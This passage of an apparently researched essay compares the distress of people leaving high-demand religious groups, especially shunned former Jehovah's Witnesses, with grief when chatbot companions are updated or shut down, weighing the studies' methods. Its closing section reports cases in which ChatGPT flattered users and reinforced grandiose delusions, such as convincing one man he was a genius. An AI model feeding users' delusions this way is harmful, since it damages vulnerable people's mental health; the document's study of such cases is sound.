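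Gasde found a similar pattern for marriage. Former members who had a good relationship with a spouse after leaving had fewer kinds of severe symptoms, even after she accounted for time since leaving. Many of these marriages seem to have been new. Having someone close may protect people from the effects of losing a community, but it is also easier to keep a marriage going when you are not depressed.

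Göransson and Holmqvist found no difference in distress between the 36 participants who had entered a group as children and the 30 who had joined as adults. This counts against the loss explanation, because people who grew up in a group should have more to lose by leaving, as their parents and childhood friends may all still be inside. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers did not compare people who had lost contact with their families and people who had not. People who grew up in a group also tended to have left longer ago, which may have given them more time to recover.

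### Vulnerability before joining

Some people may already have been unhappy, and the group may have failed to help or helped only for a while. The Belgian study supports this more than any other. Looking back, former members rated their well-being before joining at an average of 101, against 119 in the comparison data. They described less secure relationships with their parents than other people did. Seven of the 20 had a painful experience shortly before joining, such as a divorce, a bereavement or several bankruptcies. Of the four who seemed depressed at the time of the study, three had been depressed earlier in life.

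Buxant and Saroglou compare membership to a "prosthesis" that supports vulnerable people and then breaks when they leave. The idea is attractive because it combines vulnerability with loss. Someone who joined because they were lonely would be lonely again after leaving, and might feel worse for having briefly had company. Galanter's earlier research on current members is consistent with this. In *The "Moonies"* (1979), 237 members of the Unification Church reported much more distress before converting than after, though their well-being was still below that of a comparison group of the same age and sex.

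Other findings suggest that most people who join are fairly ordinary. Gasde cites estimates that about a third of recruits had psychological problems beforehand, compared with about a quarter of the general population. Among her own respondents, only 7% had received outpatient counselling before joining, and 34% received it after leaving. However, more than half had joined before they were 25, so they had had fewer years in which to seek help beforehand.

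According to Göransson and Holmqvist, a 1992 Swedish study found a sharper change among 43 former members who had attended the Bible school of Word of Life, a charismatic church. Almost a quarter had attempted suicide and 47% had experienced psychosis-like symptoms, but they had not had these problems before joining. The researchers recruited mainly through a support group, so these rates are probably much higher than the average for former members. Recruiting this way less obviously explains the change within each person, but the evidence for that change depends on what people remembered about themselves.

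Former members' memories of life before joining may be biased in either direction. Converts tend to describe their earlier lives as worse than they were, because this makes the conversion seem more worthwhile. A former member who blames the group might instead remember their youth as happier than it was. For the six Belgians whose parents brought them into a group before they were 18, "before joining" may mean little more than childhood.

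### An account learned from critics

In 1981 Trudy Solomon proposed that former members' complaints partly reflect contact with the anti-cult movement, the network of families, former members and professionals who campaign against such groups. On this view, people leave with mixed feelings and then learn from critics that the group brainwashed and damaged them. *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986), a survey of 154 former members, reached the same conclusion, finding that those who had more contact with the movement were more likely to hold negative, stereotypical views of their former group.

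People who already hate a group may be more likely to seek out its critics. The critics might also be helping people recognise something that really happened. Gasde's respondents recalled that they would have given the church an abuse score of 63 when they joined, well within the non-abusive range. They now gave it 129. Gasde thinks the church deceived its recruits and that people reinterpreted events after leaving, but the scores would be the same if people had learned to see ordinary church life as abusive. The researcher at CREST says "Hindsight builds a new frame", but the later view can be more accurate than the earlier one.

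This also explains former members' attitudes better than their distress. Someone can learn to call a group a cult without developing panic attacks. Former members who had gone through deprogramming did report more symptoms, but being held captive during deprogramming could itself cause symptoms.

A 1996 experiment tested the simpler suggestion that former members exaggerate. Aronoff and Lynn asked 58 students to answer questionnaires as if they were former cult members in treatment, and compared them with 45 real former members and 56 students who answered as themselves. The role-players claimed more symptoms than the real former members on most measures, but the real former members were more depressed than the students who answered as themselves. These results are decent evidence that most of the former members were not just playing the part of a cult victim. They bear less on Solomon's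 proposal, because people who sincerely believe an account they have learned would probably not answer like someone acting.

### Why surveys taken afterwards can't separate the causes

Suppose a woman who left a group five years ago scores high on both abuse and distress. Her leaders may have humiliated and frightened her. Her family may have cut her off, and she may now judge the whole experience by how it ended. She may have been depressed since her teens, which could make her memories of the group more negative. Or a support group may have taught her to blame all her later unhappiness on her membership. Several of these could be true at once, and her questionnaire would look the same in each case.

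Larger samples would not solve this, because the information is missing from every questionnaire. Statistically adjusting for how people remember their earlier mental health does not help much either, because that memory may depend on how they feel now.

A prospective study would measure people before they leave, and ideally before they join, then follow them for several years. High distress before joining would suggest that members were already vulnerable, and a rise during membership would suggest that the group contributed. A jump at the time of leaving would suggest that loss was a cause, especially if people who left close-knit but harmless communities showed the same jump. Possible comparisons include the army, a convent or a strict but kindly church. If people's memories of the group became harsher only after they met its critics, Solomon's proposal would be much stronger.

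Research on ordinary religion shows how much data from before people leave can change the conclusions. *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* (Jokela and Laakasuo, 2023) used four American studies that had questioned the same people repeatedly. It compared the health of 6,592 people who had attended services at least monthly and then stopped, covering up to ten years before they stopped and up to ten years after. While they were still attending, their heavy drinking and body weight were already rising and their self-rated health was declining. None of these trends got worse after they stopped. Depressive symptoms rose at the same slow rate before and after.

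Researchers who first surveyed these people after they stopped attending might well have blamed their poor health on losing their religion. A decline that began earlier can easily look like a consequence of leaving. But leaving a high-demand group is a much bigger event than giving up monthly services, so this result doesn't rule out harm from leaving one.

Studying members of high-demand groups before and after they leave is difficult because leaders may refuse access and researchers can't know in advance who will leave. Psychologists in Germany followed people for three years after they became involved with one of three religious movements. They expected those who left to go through a crisis, but the results only partly supported this. Just nine people left, all from the same Pentecostal parish, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

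### Reading chatbot users' reports

Most reports of distress after a chatbot relationship ends come from forums. People choose whether to post, just as they choose whether to join a support group, and other users then decide which posts become prominent. The top-ranked posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed were selected in both ways. Even if half of a forum's posts about a model change describe grief, the share of affected users who are grieving could be 5%.

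Forum posts can overstate or understate distress, depending on the forum. A forum for people trying to quit will attract those who find it hard and will miss those who deleted the app and moved on easily. A forum for people happy with their chatbot companions may miss those who left in distress and can't bear to read about other people's companions. Counting posts on either forum will not show how common distress is, but a detailed post can show that a certain kind of reaction exists.

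Forum posts are also poor evidence of what caused the distress. A user who feels terrible after losing a companion may be reacting to manipulation by the product or to the loss itself. They may have been lonely or depressed beforehand, which could be why they started talking to a chatbot. Forum members also learn from one another to describe what happened as addiction, bereavement or betrayal by a company. Their distress is still real, but several people using the same words are not independent evidence of the same cause.

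Chatbot researchers have some advantages. Posts are dated, so researchers can sometimes read what a person wrote months before the attachment ended instead of relying on their memory. Companies also know in advance when they will retire a model or close a service, and they can contact users who never post anywhere. They could survey a random sample before announcing the change, survey the same people again several months later, and compare them with users whose companions hadn't changed. That would be better evidence than almost anything available on former members of high-demand groups.

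## What do people grieve when a group or a chatbot is gone?

Some of the distress that former members report may come from losing people rather than from mistreatment, and this explanation is the easiest to extend to chatbot users. Neither loss is much like a death, since a former member's parents may live a few streets away but refuse to speak to them, and a chatbot may keep its name after an update has changed how it talks.

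### Ambiguous loss and disenfranchised grief

The family therapist Pauline Boss coined the term "ambiguous loss" for a loss that isn't clearly final, because the person is partly still there or might return. In the first of two forms she described, the person is physically absent, such as a missing soldier whose family can't stop thinking of him as alive. In the second, the person is still physically present but has changed, such as someone with advanced dementia who no longer behaves like the person their family knew. Relatives in either situation may not know whether to mourn or keep hoping, and mourning can feel like giving up on the person.

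Disenfranchised grief, a term from the grief researcher Kenneth Doka, is grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) explain that recognition normally assures mourners that the loss is real, their grief is proportionate and they are entitled to support. Without this recognition, people may hide how they feel.

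Ambiguous loss and disenfranchised loss can occur separately. A missing soldier's family may get a great deal of sympathy, even though they don't know whether he is dead. When a married man dies, his secret lover knows he is gone but can't easily mourn him in public.

### What former Jehovah's Witnesses lose

Much of the research on grief after leaving a high-demand group concerns Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian group with more than eight million members. Witnesses believe that Armageddon is near and that the faithful will survive it and enjoy a thousand years of paradise on earth. Elders can "disfellowship", or expel, a baptised member for offences such as sex outside marriage. Members can also resign, or "fade" by quietly no longer attending. Members must shun anyone who resigns or is expelled, and some who fade say they are shunned too.

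Ransom, Monk and Heim (2021), in *Grieving the Living*, interviewed six British former Jehovah's Witnesses whose relatives or friends in the group were shunning them. The researchers call this a "social death" because the participants had lost their place in the lives of people who were still alive. The participants described several distinct losses.

The most obvious loss is that of relatives and friends. Elders expelled Sue a few days after her wedding because they considered the marriage adulterous, and she eventually lost her parents, both sisters and all her nieces and nephews. She said it was as if everyone she knew had boarded a jumbo jet that crashed, except that "there was no closure because everyone was still living their lives". Another participant, Joanne, also described a plane crash with only one survivor, then corrected herself, saying her family and friends were not dead but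 had "dumped" her. The shared image may be a coincidence, or it may circulate among former Witnesses.

Contact doesn't always stop completely or at once. Claire's eldest son lived ten minutes away, but she had not seen him for about nine months. Her daughter still spoke to her briefly before making an excuse to go. Jo left in 1993 and kept seeing her son for another 18 years. Then, in 2011, he and his family didn't come to a dinner she had cooked, and they had shunned her ever since.

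Losing a community differs from losing particular people because a community also supplies new friends. Joanne had learned to make friends only among Witnesses. She compared life after her expulsion to *I Am Legend*, a film in which almost everyone else has died. Sue had no friends outside the group and did not know how to behave with outsiders, which made it harder to replace the people she had lost.

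Members also lose a purpose when they leave. Jehovah's Witnesses spend more than two billion hours a year preaching, or about five hours a week each. As a Witness, Sue judged herself by how many hours she preached and how often she spoke up at meetings. After she left, she no longer had that "measuring stick".

Former members may also grieve the future they expected. Joanne still believed the doctrine when elders expelled her in 2013, so she had lost her place in paradise and could expect to die at Armageddon. Someone who has stopped believing is free of that fear, but may have to plan for an old age they never expected to reach. *Piecing everything together again* (2025), another qualitative study of former Witnesses, found that forming a new worldview and new relationships was often slow and difficult.

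These losses don't always occur together. A person can leave a community with some relief and still mourn one or two people in it. Jo, who had few friends in the congregation and a career as a nurse, found leaving fairly easy, but she grieved for her best friend "as if she died". John left with his mother and brother and felt closer to them afterwards, though his father, sister and grandparents kept their distance.

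Six interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found two participants among the interviewer's acquaintances and four through Facebook forums. The interviewer was a former Witness herself, which probably helped her understand the answers but may also have shaped them. The worst outcomes had several possible causes. Sophie went into hospital with what doctors called "reactive psychosis" after the group expelled her. She said elders had expelled her for exposing domestic violence, and she also lost custody of her ten-year-old son for five years, so grief over shunning can't be the whole explanation in her case.

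A larger study supports this. In *You're going to go into some really dark, dark places*, Grendele, Flax and Bapir Tardy (2023) interviewed 21 British people whom the Witnesses had officially shunned. Their companion article, *Experiencing religious shunning* (Grendele, Bapir Tardy and Flax, 2023), draws on that research and concludes that losing family and friends is the main cause of harm from shunning, and that the effects last. This fits Göransson and Holmqvist's suspicion that lost relationships explained the risk of self-harm among the Swedish former members. However, everyone interviewed in the British study had been shunned, so it can't show how former Witnesses fare when their relatives stay in touch.

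Testoni, Toniolo and colleagues (2019) define the loss differently in *Self-Appropriation between Social Mourning and Individuation*, where they describe the mourning after leaving as grief for a lost social identity. They found high levels of distress among former Jehovah's Witnesses, often with panic attacks, depression, alcoholism or a fear of death. They also describe three phases, in which people detach from the group and feel the loss, go through a crisis of grief, and finally accept and assert who they are. Most people's experience is probably less orderly than this, since people tend to put a crisis in order when they look back on it. But if the account is broadly right, some former members would grieve even if nobody shunned them. According to Ransom and colleagues, everyone in Testoni's study had chosen to leave, so choosing to leave does not prevent grief.

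### Grieving for people who are still alive

Ransom and colleagues compare shunning with having a relative go missing, the classic example of ambiguous loss. Relatives of missing people often don't know whether the person is alive. Sue knew that her parents were alive, but she couldn't know whether they would ever speak to her again.

The Witnesses also offer a way back, which makes the loss look reversible. After elders expelled Claire at 15, she could return only by sitting at the back of the hall at meetings while everybody ignored her. Sophie tried five times to get reinstated and failed each time. Unlike a bereaved daughter, a shunned daughter might get her mother back if she apologises and submits to the group. This may make it harder to stop hoping, and may leave people feeling partly to blame for the continuing separation.

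Someone whose relatives shun them has often lost the people who would normally offer comfort, whereas a missing person's family can at least grieve together.

Their grief may also be disenfranchised, or not recognized as legitimate, by both members and outsiders. Members are likely to see the separation as the proper result of breaking the rules. Outsiders may be sympathetic but puzzled, or may congratulate the person on escaping. Claire said the feeling was hard to explain to anybody who hadn't "actually been in that place", and that talking to other former Witnesses online had helped her a lot.

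### Grief after a chatbot update

The largest study of grief among chatbot users concerns two updates that changed companions without removing them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. According to Boles, the researchers compared posts from the 30 days before each update with those from the 30 days after. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it explicitly expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

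Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5's launch in advance, but many users missed the old model's warmth and flattery.

| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Loss-related posts that mentioned mental health |
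|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5), August 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common after both updates. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental-health posts used terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". De Freitas pointed out that the study measures language and makes no diagnoses.

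The study's main strength is that these users were writing within weeks of an event with a known date. A sharp rise in negative posts right after an update is good evidence that the update upset people.

It is weaker evidence about how many of them were grieving. Someone annoyed by GPT-5's answers to coding questions would also write a negative post, so the rise from 20% to 33% does not mean another 13% of users were grieving. People who rarely posted may also have come to complain, so the posts before and after may have come from somewhat different people.

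The mental-health figures are also easy to misread because they are shares of posts about loss, not of all posts or all users. If one post in ten expressed loss, for example, a figure of 20% would amount to 2% of all posts. A mention of depression might be a figure of speech, or it might describe a reaction to the update, an older illness or even a benefit of using the chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes an X user who wrote that GPT-4o, the model GPT-5 replaced, "saved me from anxiety and depression".

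The shift was larger on the Replika forum, which Boles links to the app's focus on intimate relationships. That is plausible, but the updates also differed in other ways. Replika withdrew a feature that some people saw as part of a romance. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, so some ChatGPT users had their old companion back for much of the 30 days that the study counts as "after".

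De Freitas predicts that Reddit posters, who may be unusually heavy users, reacted more strongly than the average person would. He suspects that the apps' design and differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline, both contributed to the reactions.

### When the companion still answers

After an update, the user can often open the same app, see the same name and read the old conversations. This resembles the form of ambiguous loss that Boss associates with dementia, in which someone is present but changed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies her idea to posts from five forums about chatbots, and found that many users think of the companion as separate from the company's software. One wrote that a companion was "trapped behind the Safety Layer", as if it were intact but unable to speak.

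Other users thought the companion and the model were the same thing. One had created a family of characters with GPT-4o and concluded that GPT-5 would inherit the characters' memories but they "wouldn't be the same beings". This user had a reason to mourn, but the user with the trapped companion had a reason to keep trying to get it back. How ambiguous the loss is therefore depends partly on what the user believes the companion is.

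In a preliminary search by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a language model identified 86,551 of 307,717 posts (28%) as being about endings, which is probably an overcount. When two of the researchers read 500 random posts, they judged that only 10% were relevant, and that 27 of the 68 posts the model had selected from this sample were mistakes. The definition was also broad enough to include cancelled subscriptions and lost phones. The researchers based their conclusions on about 800 posts that they analysed by hand.

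In those posts, grief tended to be intense when people gave the companion a name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or relative. People who called it "it" mostly complained about a faulty service. However, the researchers judged both the relationship and the grief from the same posts. Some people may write emotionally about everything, which would make the relationship and the grief look more closely linked than they are.

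Lai's study of the protests over GPT-4o better shows how often grief appeared alongside other complaints. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. About 6% did both. One user was "in full grief mode" over a companion called Hugh and wished there had been a chance to say goodbye. Another wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

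The 27% figure comes from people reading the posts. When Lai searched for a list of words and phrases expressing grief, attachment and betrayal, the share was only about 14%. Slight differences between the categories explain some of the gap, but estimates of this kind also depend heavily on the method.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate. #Keep4o was also a campaign to bring the model back, so its supporters had a reason to stress their suffering and their anger at OpenAI, though their grief could still be sincere. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after saying that it had built the model's warmth into newer ones. Four people with AI companions told Semafor, for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, that some users were still mourning it.

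Other people often don't accept that there is anything to mourn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call this disenfranchised grief and say that users face dismissal or mockery. They quote a married man who had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He deleted the app because he loved his wife and children and was spending more and more time in that world. Afterwards he felt empty and "broken", although he knew the knight was "just lines of code". He had lost both the character and a place where he felt peace and freedom, and his family were probably the hardest people to tell.

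Khan and Blagrove suggest that users may play down their distress because they expect others to judge them. Surveys that ask users directly may therefore miss some of their grief.

### When the whole service closes

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, giving researchers an early chance to study a more complete loss. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure and surveyed about 60 of them. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, users had a few days' warning and could say goodbye. A man using the name Mike told Banks he felt he was "losing the love of my life", a companion called Anne.

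Syracuse University's School of Information Studies reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Some saw the closure as a product reaching the end of its life, some as a break-up and some as a death. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that users organised digital funerals.

Banks's participants understood that the chatbot was not a person, but told her that their feelings about the connection were real. Friends can therefore acknowledge disenfranchised grief, the kind that others often don't recognize, without pretending that the companion was human. Banks worries that without that acknowledgment, people may go through "deep grief with no support".

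A closure is less ambiguous than an update because the chatbot no longer replies, but it isn't necessarily final for the user. Mike hoped that Anne could come back, and some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Sixth Tone reported that some people in China faced a similar situation when companion features closed in July 2026.

Banks's study shows that strong grief among Soulmate's users was possible as early as 2023, with models much weaker than today's. She recruited through a forum, so her study can't establish what proportion of users felt it.

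### How the two losses differ

A former member may lose dozens of people at once, all of them alive but refusing contact. A former Jehovah's Witness, for example, has to look for new company without the support of the old community. A chatbot user usually loses one companion, and the product often stays available in altered form. Most users keep their relatives and friends, and any user forum they belong to may become more active after an update.

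Rejection is the other large difference. Claire had to live with knowing that her son was ten minutes away and had decided not to see her. A user may feel rejected when a companion stops responding romantically, but the company made that change, not the companion, usually for everyone at once and without knowing the individual user. This probably hurts less than rejection by one's own child, although it may cause more anger at the company.

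The number of relationships someone loses can also be a poor guide to how much they have lost. Some of Banks's participants had started using Soulmate because they were isolated or had lost someone, so one companion may have provided much of their company. Semafor describes Abbey, a 45-year-old mother who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT and was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Losing that companion would leave much of her day empty and might end plans she had made around the marriage. Jo left a whole congregation, but she compared losing one friend to a death.

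The comparison is weaker for loss of purpose. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that their preaching can help save people from destruction. Few companion chatbots give their users a similar mission, apart from those in the small movements that treat a chatbot as a source of revelation.

### Is it "comparable to bereavement"?

Khan and Blagrove write that users who lose an artificial companion experience "grief comparable to bereavement". The evidence they cite includes Banks's survey, earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues on Replika, and an analysis of teenagers' Reddit posts. These studies give good reason to think that some users feel sadness and longing and describe them in the language of bereavement, but they do not show that chatbot users and bereaved people score about the same on a measure of grief.

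Khan and Blagrove add that users mourn far more than people normally do when a consumer product fails. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that their grief is comparable to bereavement, since someone can miss a chatbot far more than a broken phone and still far less than a dead husband.

Their own classification of the evidence is more cautious. They reserve "attachment" for a bond in which a person turns to a particular partner for safety when distressed and, at other times, uses that partner as a secure base for exploring the world. By this standard, the earlier Replika research shows only an "affectional tie", a lasting, emotionally important bond with a specific partner whose loss causes distress, because nobody had tested whether Replika provided security. Most chatbot researchers define attachment less strictly, and grief does not require attachment in the strict sense, since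 people also mourn friends and relatives who never made them feel safe.

The paper also overstates the evidence when it treats shutdowns as "clear empirical proof" of severe physiological disruption. Khan and Blagrove found that no study had both the strongest physiological measurements and the strongest evidence of a relationship. The studies of grief after a shutdown relied on what users said or wrote. The paper also describes these separations as unannounced and without any possibility of reunion, but Soulmate's users had a few days' notice and GPT-4o came back within days.

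Even less is known about how long the grief lasts. De Freitas and colleagues covered 30 days after each update, Lai covered nine days in total, and Banks questioned people in the days around the closure. None of these studies shows whether users are still grieving a year later, or whether they struggle to work or look after themselves. The interviews with former Witnesses are few and retrospective, but they show that this kind of loss can last. Jo's son had been shunning her for six years, and Sue was still describing the plane crash nearly three decades after she finally left.

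In a fair test, researchers would give chatbot users the same questionnaire that psychologists use with bereaved people, changing only the references to a death. They would need to recruit users who don't post on forums, question them several times over at least a year, and compare them with people who had lost a spouse, a friend or a pet. People going through a break-up would also be a useful comparison, since many users describe losing the chatbot as a break-up.

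The test would have to use questionnaire scores rather than diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association's definition of prolonged grief disorder requires the death of someone close, so neither Claire nor a Replika user could receive the diagnosis for these losses.

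## What happens to a person's sense of self after leaving?

Someone who leaves a high-demand group can lose a role, a daily routine and a worldview. The role may end in a day, when the member resigns or leaders expel them. The prayers, meetings and recruiting stop too, leaving many hours to fill. The worldview often fades more slowly, and a person who has left may still half-believe that everyone outside the group is evil. Finding replacements usually takes much longer than losing the originals, and until then former members may struggle to say who they are.

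### Becoming an "ex"

Ebaugh (1988), in *Becoming an Ex*, gave the best-known general account of this process, which she called role exit. A sociologist who had once been a Catholic nun, Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had left an important role, including former doctors, police officers, convicts and nuns. She found four common stages:

1. People become disillusioned with the role.
2. They look for alternatives.
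3. A turning point triggers the final decision to leave.
4. They create an identity as an "ex".

The final stage lasts longest because the old role continues to affect how people see themselves and how others treat them. For example, a former nun who becomes a professor still sees herself partly as a former nun, and others partly treat her as one.

Ebaugh concentrated on voluntary exits, so her stages fit some former members poorly. A doctor can explore other careers while still seeing patients, but a member of a closed group may know hardly anyone outside it. Someone the group expels may not have started doubting. They lose the role first and go through the earlier stages afterwards, if at all.

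### Between two worlds

Two Nordic interview studies cover the period after leaving in detail. In *Being in-between*, Hadding, Semb and colleagues (2023) interviewed former members in Sweden for about an hour each, using the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of questions that helps psychiatrists learn how a patient's culture shapes their understanding of illness. In *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed people in Finland for one to two hours about leaving "high-cost" religious groups, a term similar in meaning to "high-demand".

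| | Hadding and colleagues | Björkmark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 (9 women, 2 men) | 18 (13 women, 5 men) |
| Members since birth | 7 | 14 |
| Former groups | 9 mainly religious, 2 mainly ideological | 7 Jehovah's Witnesses, 5 Laestadians (a Lutheran revival movement), 6 from other churches |
| Years since leaving | 1 to 46 | 1 to 35 |
| Recruitment | Facebook and personal referrals | Mainly a support organisation for people harmed by religion |
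| Main themes | Culture and identity; the in-between time; needs and meaning-making; persistent problems | Fear and guilt; sorrow over losses; feeling "broken"; building a new identity; freedom and joy |

The Swedish participants described an "in-between time" when they had left the group physically but not psychologically. One felt terrible anxiety after saying anything even slightly negative about the group, and feared dying on the spot. Another missed the friends and the feeling of belonging, and partly wanted to go back. A third found their past so hard to explain that they told people they had gone to boarding school.

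Some of them also had trouble recognising their own feelings. Their groups had taught them that unhappiness was a sign of sin or of not trying hard enough, so they had learned to suppress it. This probably makes it harder to build a new identity, because people need some idea of what they feel before they can decide how they want to live.

The Finnish participants described something similar. One compared leaving to being an immigrant who has to abandon every familiar way of doing things. The group had told them what to think, which some remembered as easier in a way. Making their own choices was both liberating and difficult. One was asking "what am I, who am I, what do I believe in" at 50. Another had left 35 years earlier and felt the process was still going on.

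Many also felt happier. Finnish participants described relief, and some said it was like getting out of prison, though at first they alternated between feeling free and feeling afraid. A Swedish participant who used to think humanity was on the brink of doom now enjoyed life. Another said the group had done a lot of damage but had also taught them to talk to strangers and stand up for their beliefs, skills they still found useful.

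Björkmark and colleagues say that all their participants went through an identity crisis. But they deliberately looked for people who had found leaving difficult, so their study can't show how common such crises are. Hadding and colleagues reported themes regardless of how many people mentioned them, and found no clear timetable for the in-between period. Everyone in their study also described potentially traumatic experiences in the group, in some cases including incest and starvation. Some of the confusion may therefore come from trauma, and people who leave strict but kinder groups might be less confused.

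### Joining as an adult and growing up in a group

Someone who joined a cult at 25 can remember the friends, opinions and plans they had before. Björkmark and colleagues found that people who joined as adults had often kept some connection with the outside world, and that family and friends supported them after they left. One Swedish participant said that friendships they thought they had lost when they joined were coming back.

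People who grew up in a group have no earlier adult identity to recover. One Finnish participant felt she had been "marinated" in shame and fear throughout her childhood. Someone like her has to work out for the first time which of her habits and values she would have chosen.

People who join as adults have to live with having chosen to join. The Finnish participants who joined as adults felt guilty about it and felt that they now deserved their hardships. They also cannot simply resume their old lives, because a person who joined at 20 and leaves at 45 would have changed a great deal even without joining.

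The evidence for this distinction is limited. Björkmark and colleagues call the difference "significant", but they did not design their study to compare the two groups, and only four of their 18 participants had joined as adults. Göransson and Holmqvist's larger survey found no difference in distress. Both findings could be right, since rebuilding a life and building one for the first time are different tasks but may be equally distressing.

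### The dispute over "pseudo-identity"

Some clinicians think the identity people have in a cult is not really theirs. West and Martin (1994), in *Pseudo-Identity and the Treatment of Personality Change*, argued that people under prolonged stress or manipulation can develop a "pseudo-identity", which covers the original personality without erasing it. They based this on clinical observations and on cases of prisoners of war, hostages and cult members.

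West and Martin give the example of Solomon Perel, a Jewish teenager who survived the Second World War by posing as a non-Jewish German called Jupp and served in the German army. For years afterwards, he sometimes had to check whether Sol or Jupp was answering a question. West and Martin describe something similar in former cult members, who switch abruptly between two ways of behaving, which clinicians call "floating". Therapy then aims to restore the original identity and treat the remaining trauma. They say a few weeks back in familiar surroundings are sometimes enough for the pseudo-identity to disappear.

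This may ring true to parents whose child seems to have become a different person, but Perel was hiding from people who would have killed him, while most converts sincerely believe what they profess. West and Martin accept that recruits, with rare exceptions, join "voluntarily", though they put the word in quotation marks. They would reply that a group can manipulate people into sincere belief. That may explain where the belief came from, but it does not show that a separate, truer personality survives underneath. People also change a great deal after marrying, joining the army or converting to a mainstream religion.

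*A Qualitative Study of the Experiences of Former Bible-based Cult Members* (Mallett, 2000) offers an alternative, based on interviews with ten former long-term members. Mallett concluded that membership was an active process in which people switched from an individual identity to a group one. She found social identity theory useful for explaining this. The theory treats belonging to groups as a normal part of anyone's sense of self, so a devout member is the same person with one identity dominating the others. After leaving, her participants had to join the outsiders they had learned to see as "them", and some lost their sense of purpose or struggled to make decisions. Ten interviews are too few to settle which theory is right, and Mallett thought no single theory could explain everything her participants described.

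Supporters of the pseudo-identity idea disagree about what a pseudo-identity is. West and Martin regard it as a form of dissociation, a disruption in how the mind normally holds a personality together. Jenkinson (2008), in *An Investigation into Cult Pseudo-Personality*, rejects that explanation and three others. She prefers "introjection", in which a recruit takes in the group's beliefs without thinking them over. Testing the pseudo-identity idea properly would again require data from before people join. "Floating" seems a useful description of what some people experience, but without such data, the existence of a buried original self remains a guess.

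The idea is least helpful for people who grew up in a group, because they never had a chance to form an original identity that a therapist could restore. They were the majority in both Nordic studies. The idea might also encourage people to disown things they would rather keep, such as the Swedish participant's confidence with strangers.

### What a companion knows about its user

Companion users rarely lose a whole way of life, but they may lose a companion that seemed to know them. Lai cites research by Jaime Banks suggesting that deep attachment can form quickly as users confide in a companion and build a shared history with it. After the relationship ends, the user still remembers that history but can no longer talk about it with the companion. If they had told only the companion about a fear or an ambition, nobody they can still talk to knows that part of them.

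Many users try to save what the companion knew. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe people exporting chat logs, personality prompts and snapshots of the companion's memory to recreate it elsewhere. This can preserve the facts, but perhaps not the feeling of being known. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a user who was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves" on GPT-5. The user knew that others had transferred their companions successfully, but thought it would be almost impossible with their own.

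Some users also lose a role. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found people celebrating engagements and marriages to their companions, and some wore real rings. The married man who role-played as a prince lost both his own character and the knight who protected him.

For most adults, though, these are probably parts of a larger life. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who gave up AI and social media and put more time into schoolwork, exercise and seeing people. This is one post by someone pleased with their progress, so it shows only that such a return is possible. Researchers don't seem to have measured whether companion users become less sure of who they are after the attachment ends.

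### Losing a mission

People leaving an AI-associated delusion describe a more drastic change. One of the most detailed accounts is *Surviving AI Psychosis*, by the technology founder Anthony Tan. He spent months developing a moral theory with ChatGPT that he hoped would protect humanity from superintelligent AI. The conversations made him feel "chosen and brilliant", and eventually essential to humanity's survival. In December 2024, he went into hospital with psychosis for about three weeks. Afterwards, he writes, there is no special mission: "You're just plain old you." He adds that the altered state can be so pleasurable that some people stop taking their medication to get it back.

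Allan Brooks, the recruiter who thought he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, also believed it had made ChatGPT sentient and exposed a serious cybersecurity threat, and he phoned government authorities in two countries to warn them. When he stopped believing this, he told ChatGPT that it had convinced him he was a genius. "I'm just a fool with dreams and a phone," he wrote, in a message quoted in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. He felt intense shame and had suicidal thoughts, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

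The same article describes James, who spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI and thought of this as "a top secret mission between me and the bot". He recognised himself when he read about Brooks. He admitted to KION that what he had actually built was "very slightly cool".

Such dramatic missions may be fairly rare, even among people who report harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from affected users and people close to them. The researchers judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, 58 of which involved grandiose beliefs. Only 14 of the 185 reports clearly described a messianic mission or a plan to save the world, though others may have left this out.

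The evidence also comes largely from one network. The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped found and that he and James moderate, collected all 185 reports. It also supplied some of the chat logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 19 users. Members' accounts may therefore have influenced one another, but the logs were recorded during the conversations themselves. One user tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions, so this person didn't invent the role in hindsight.

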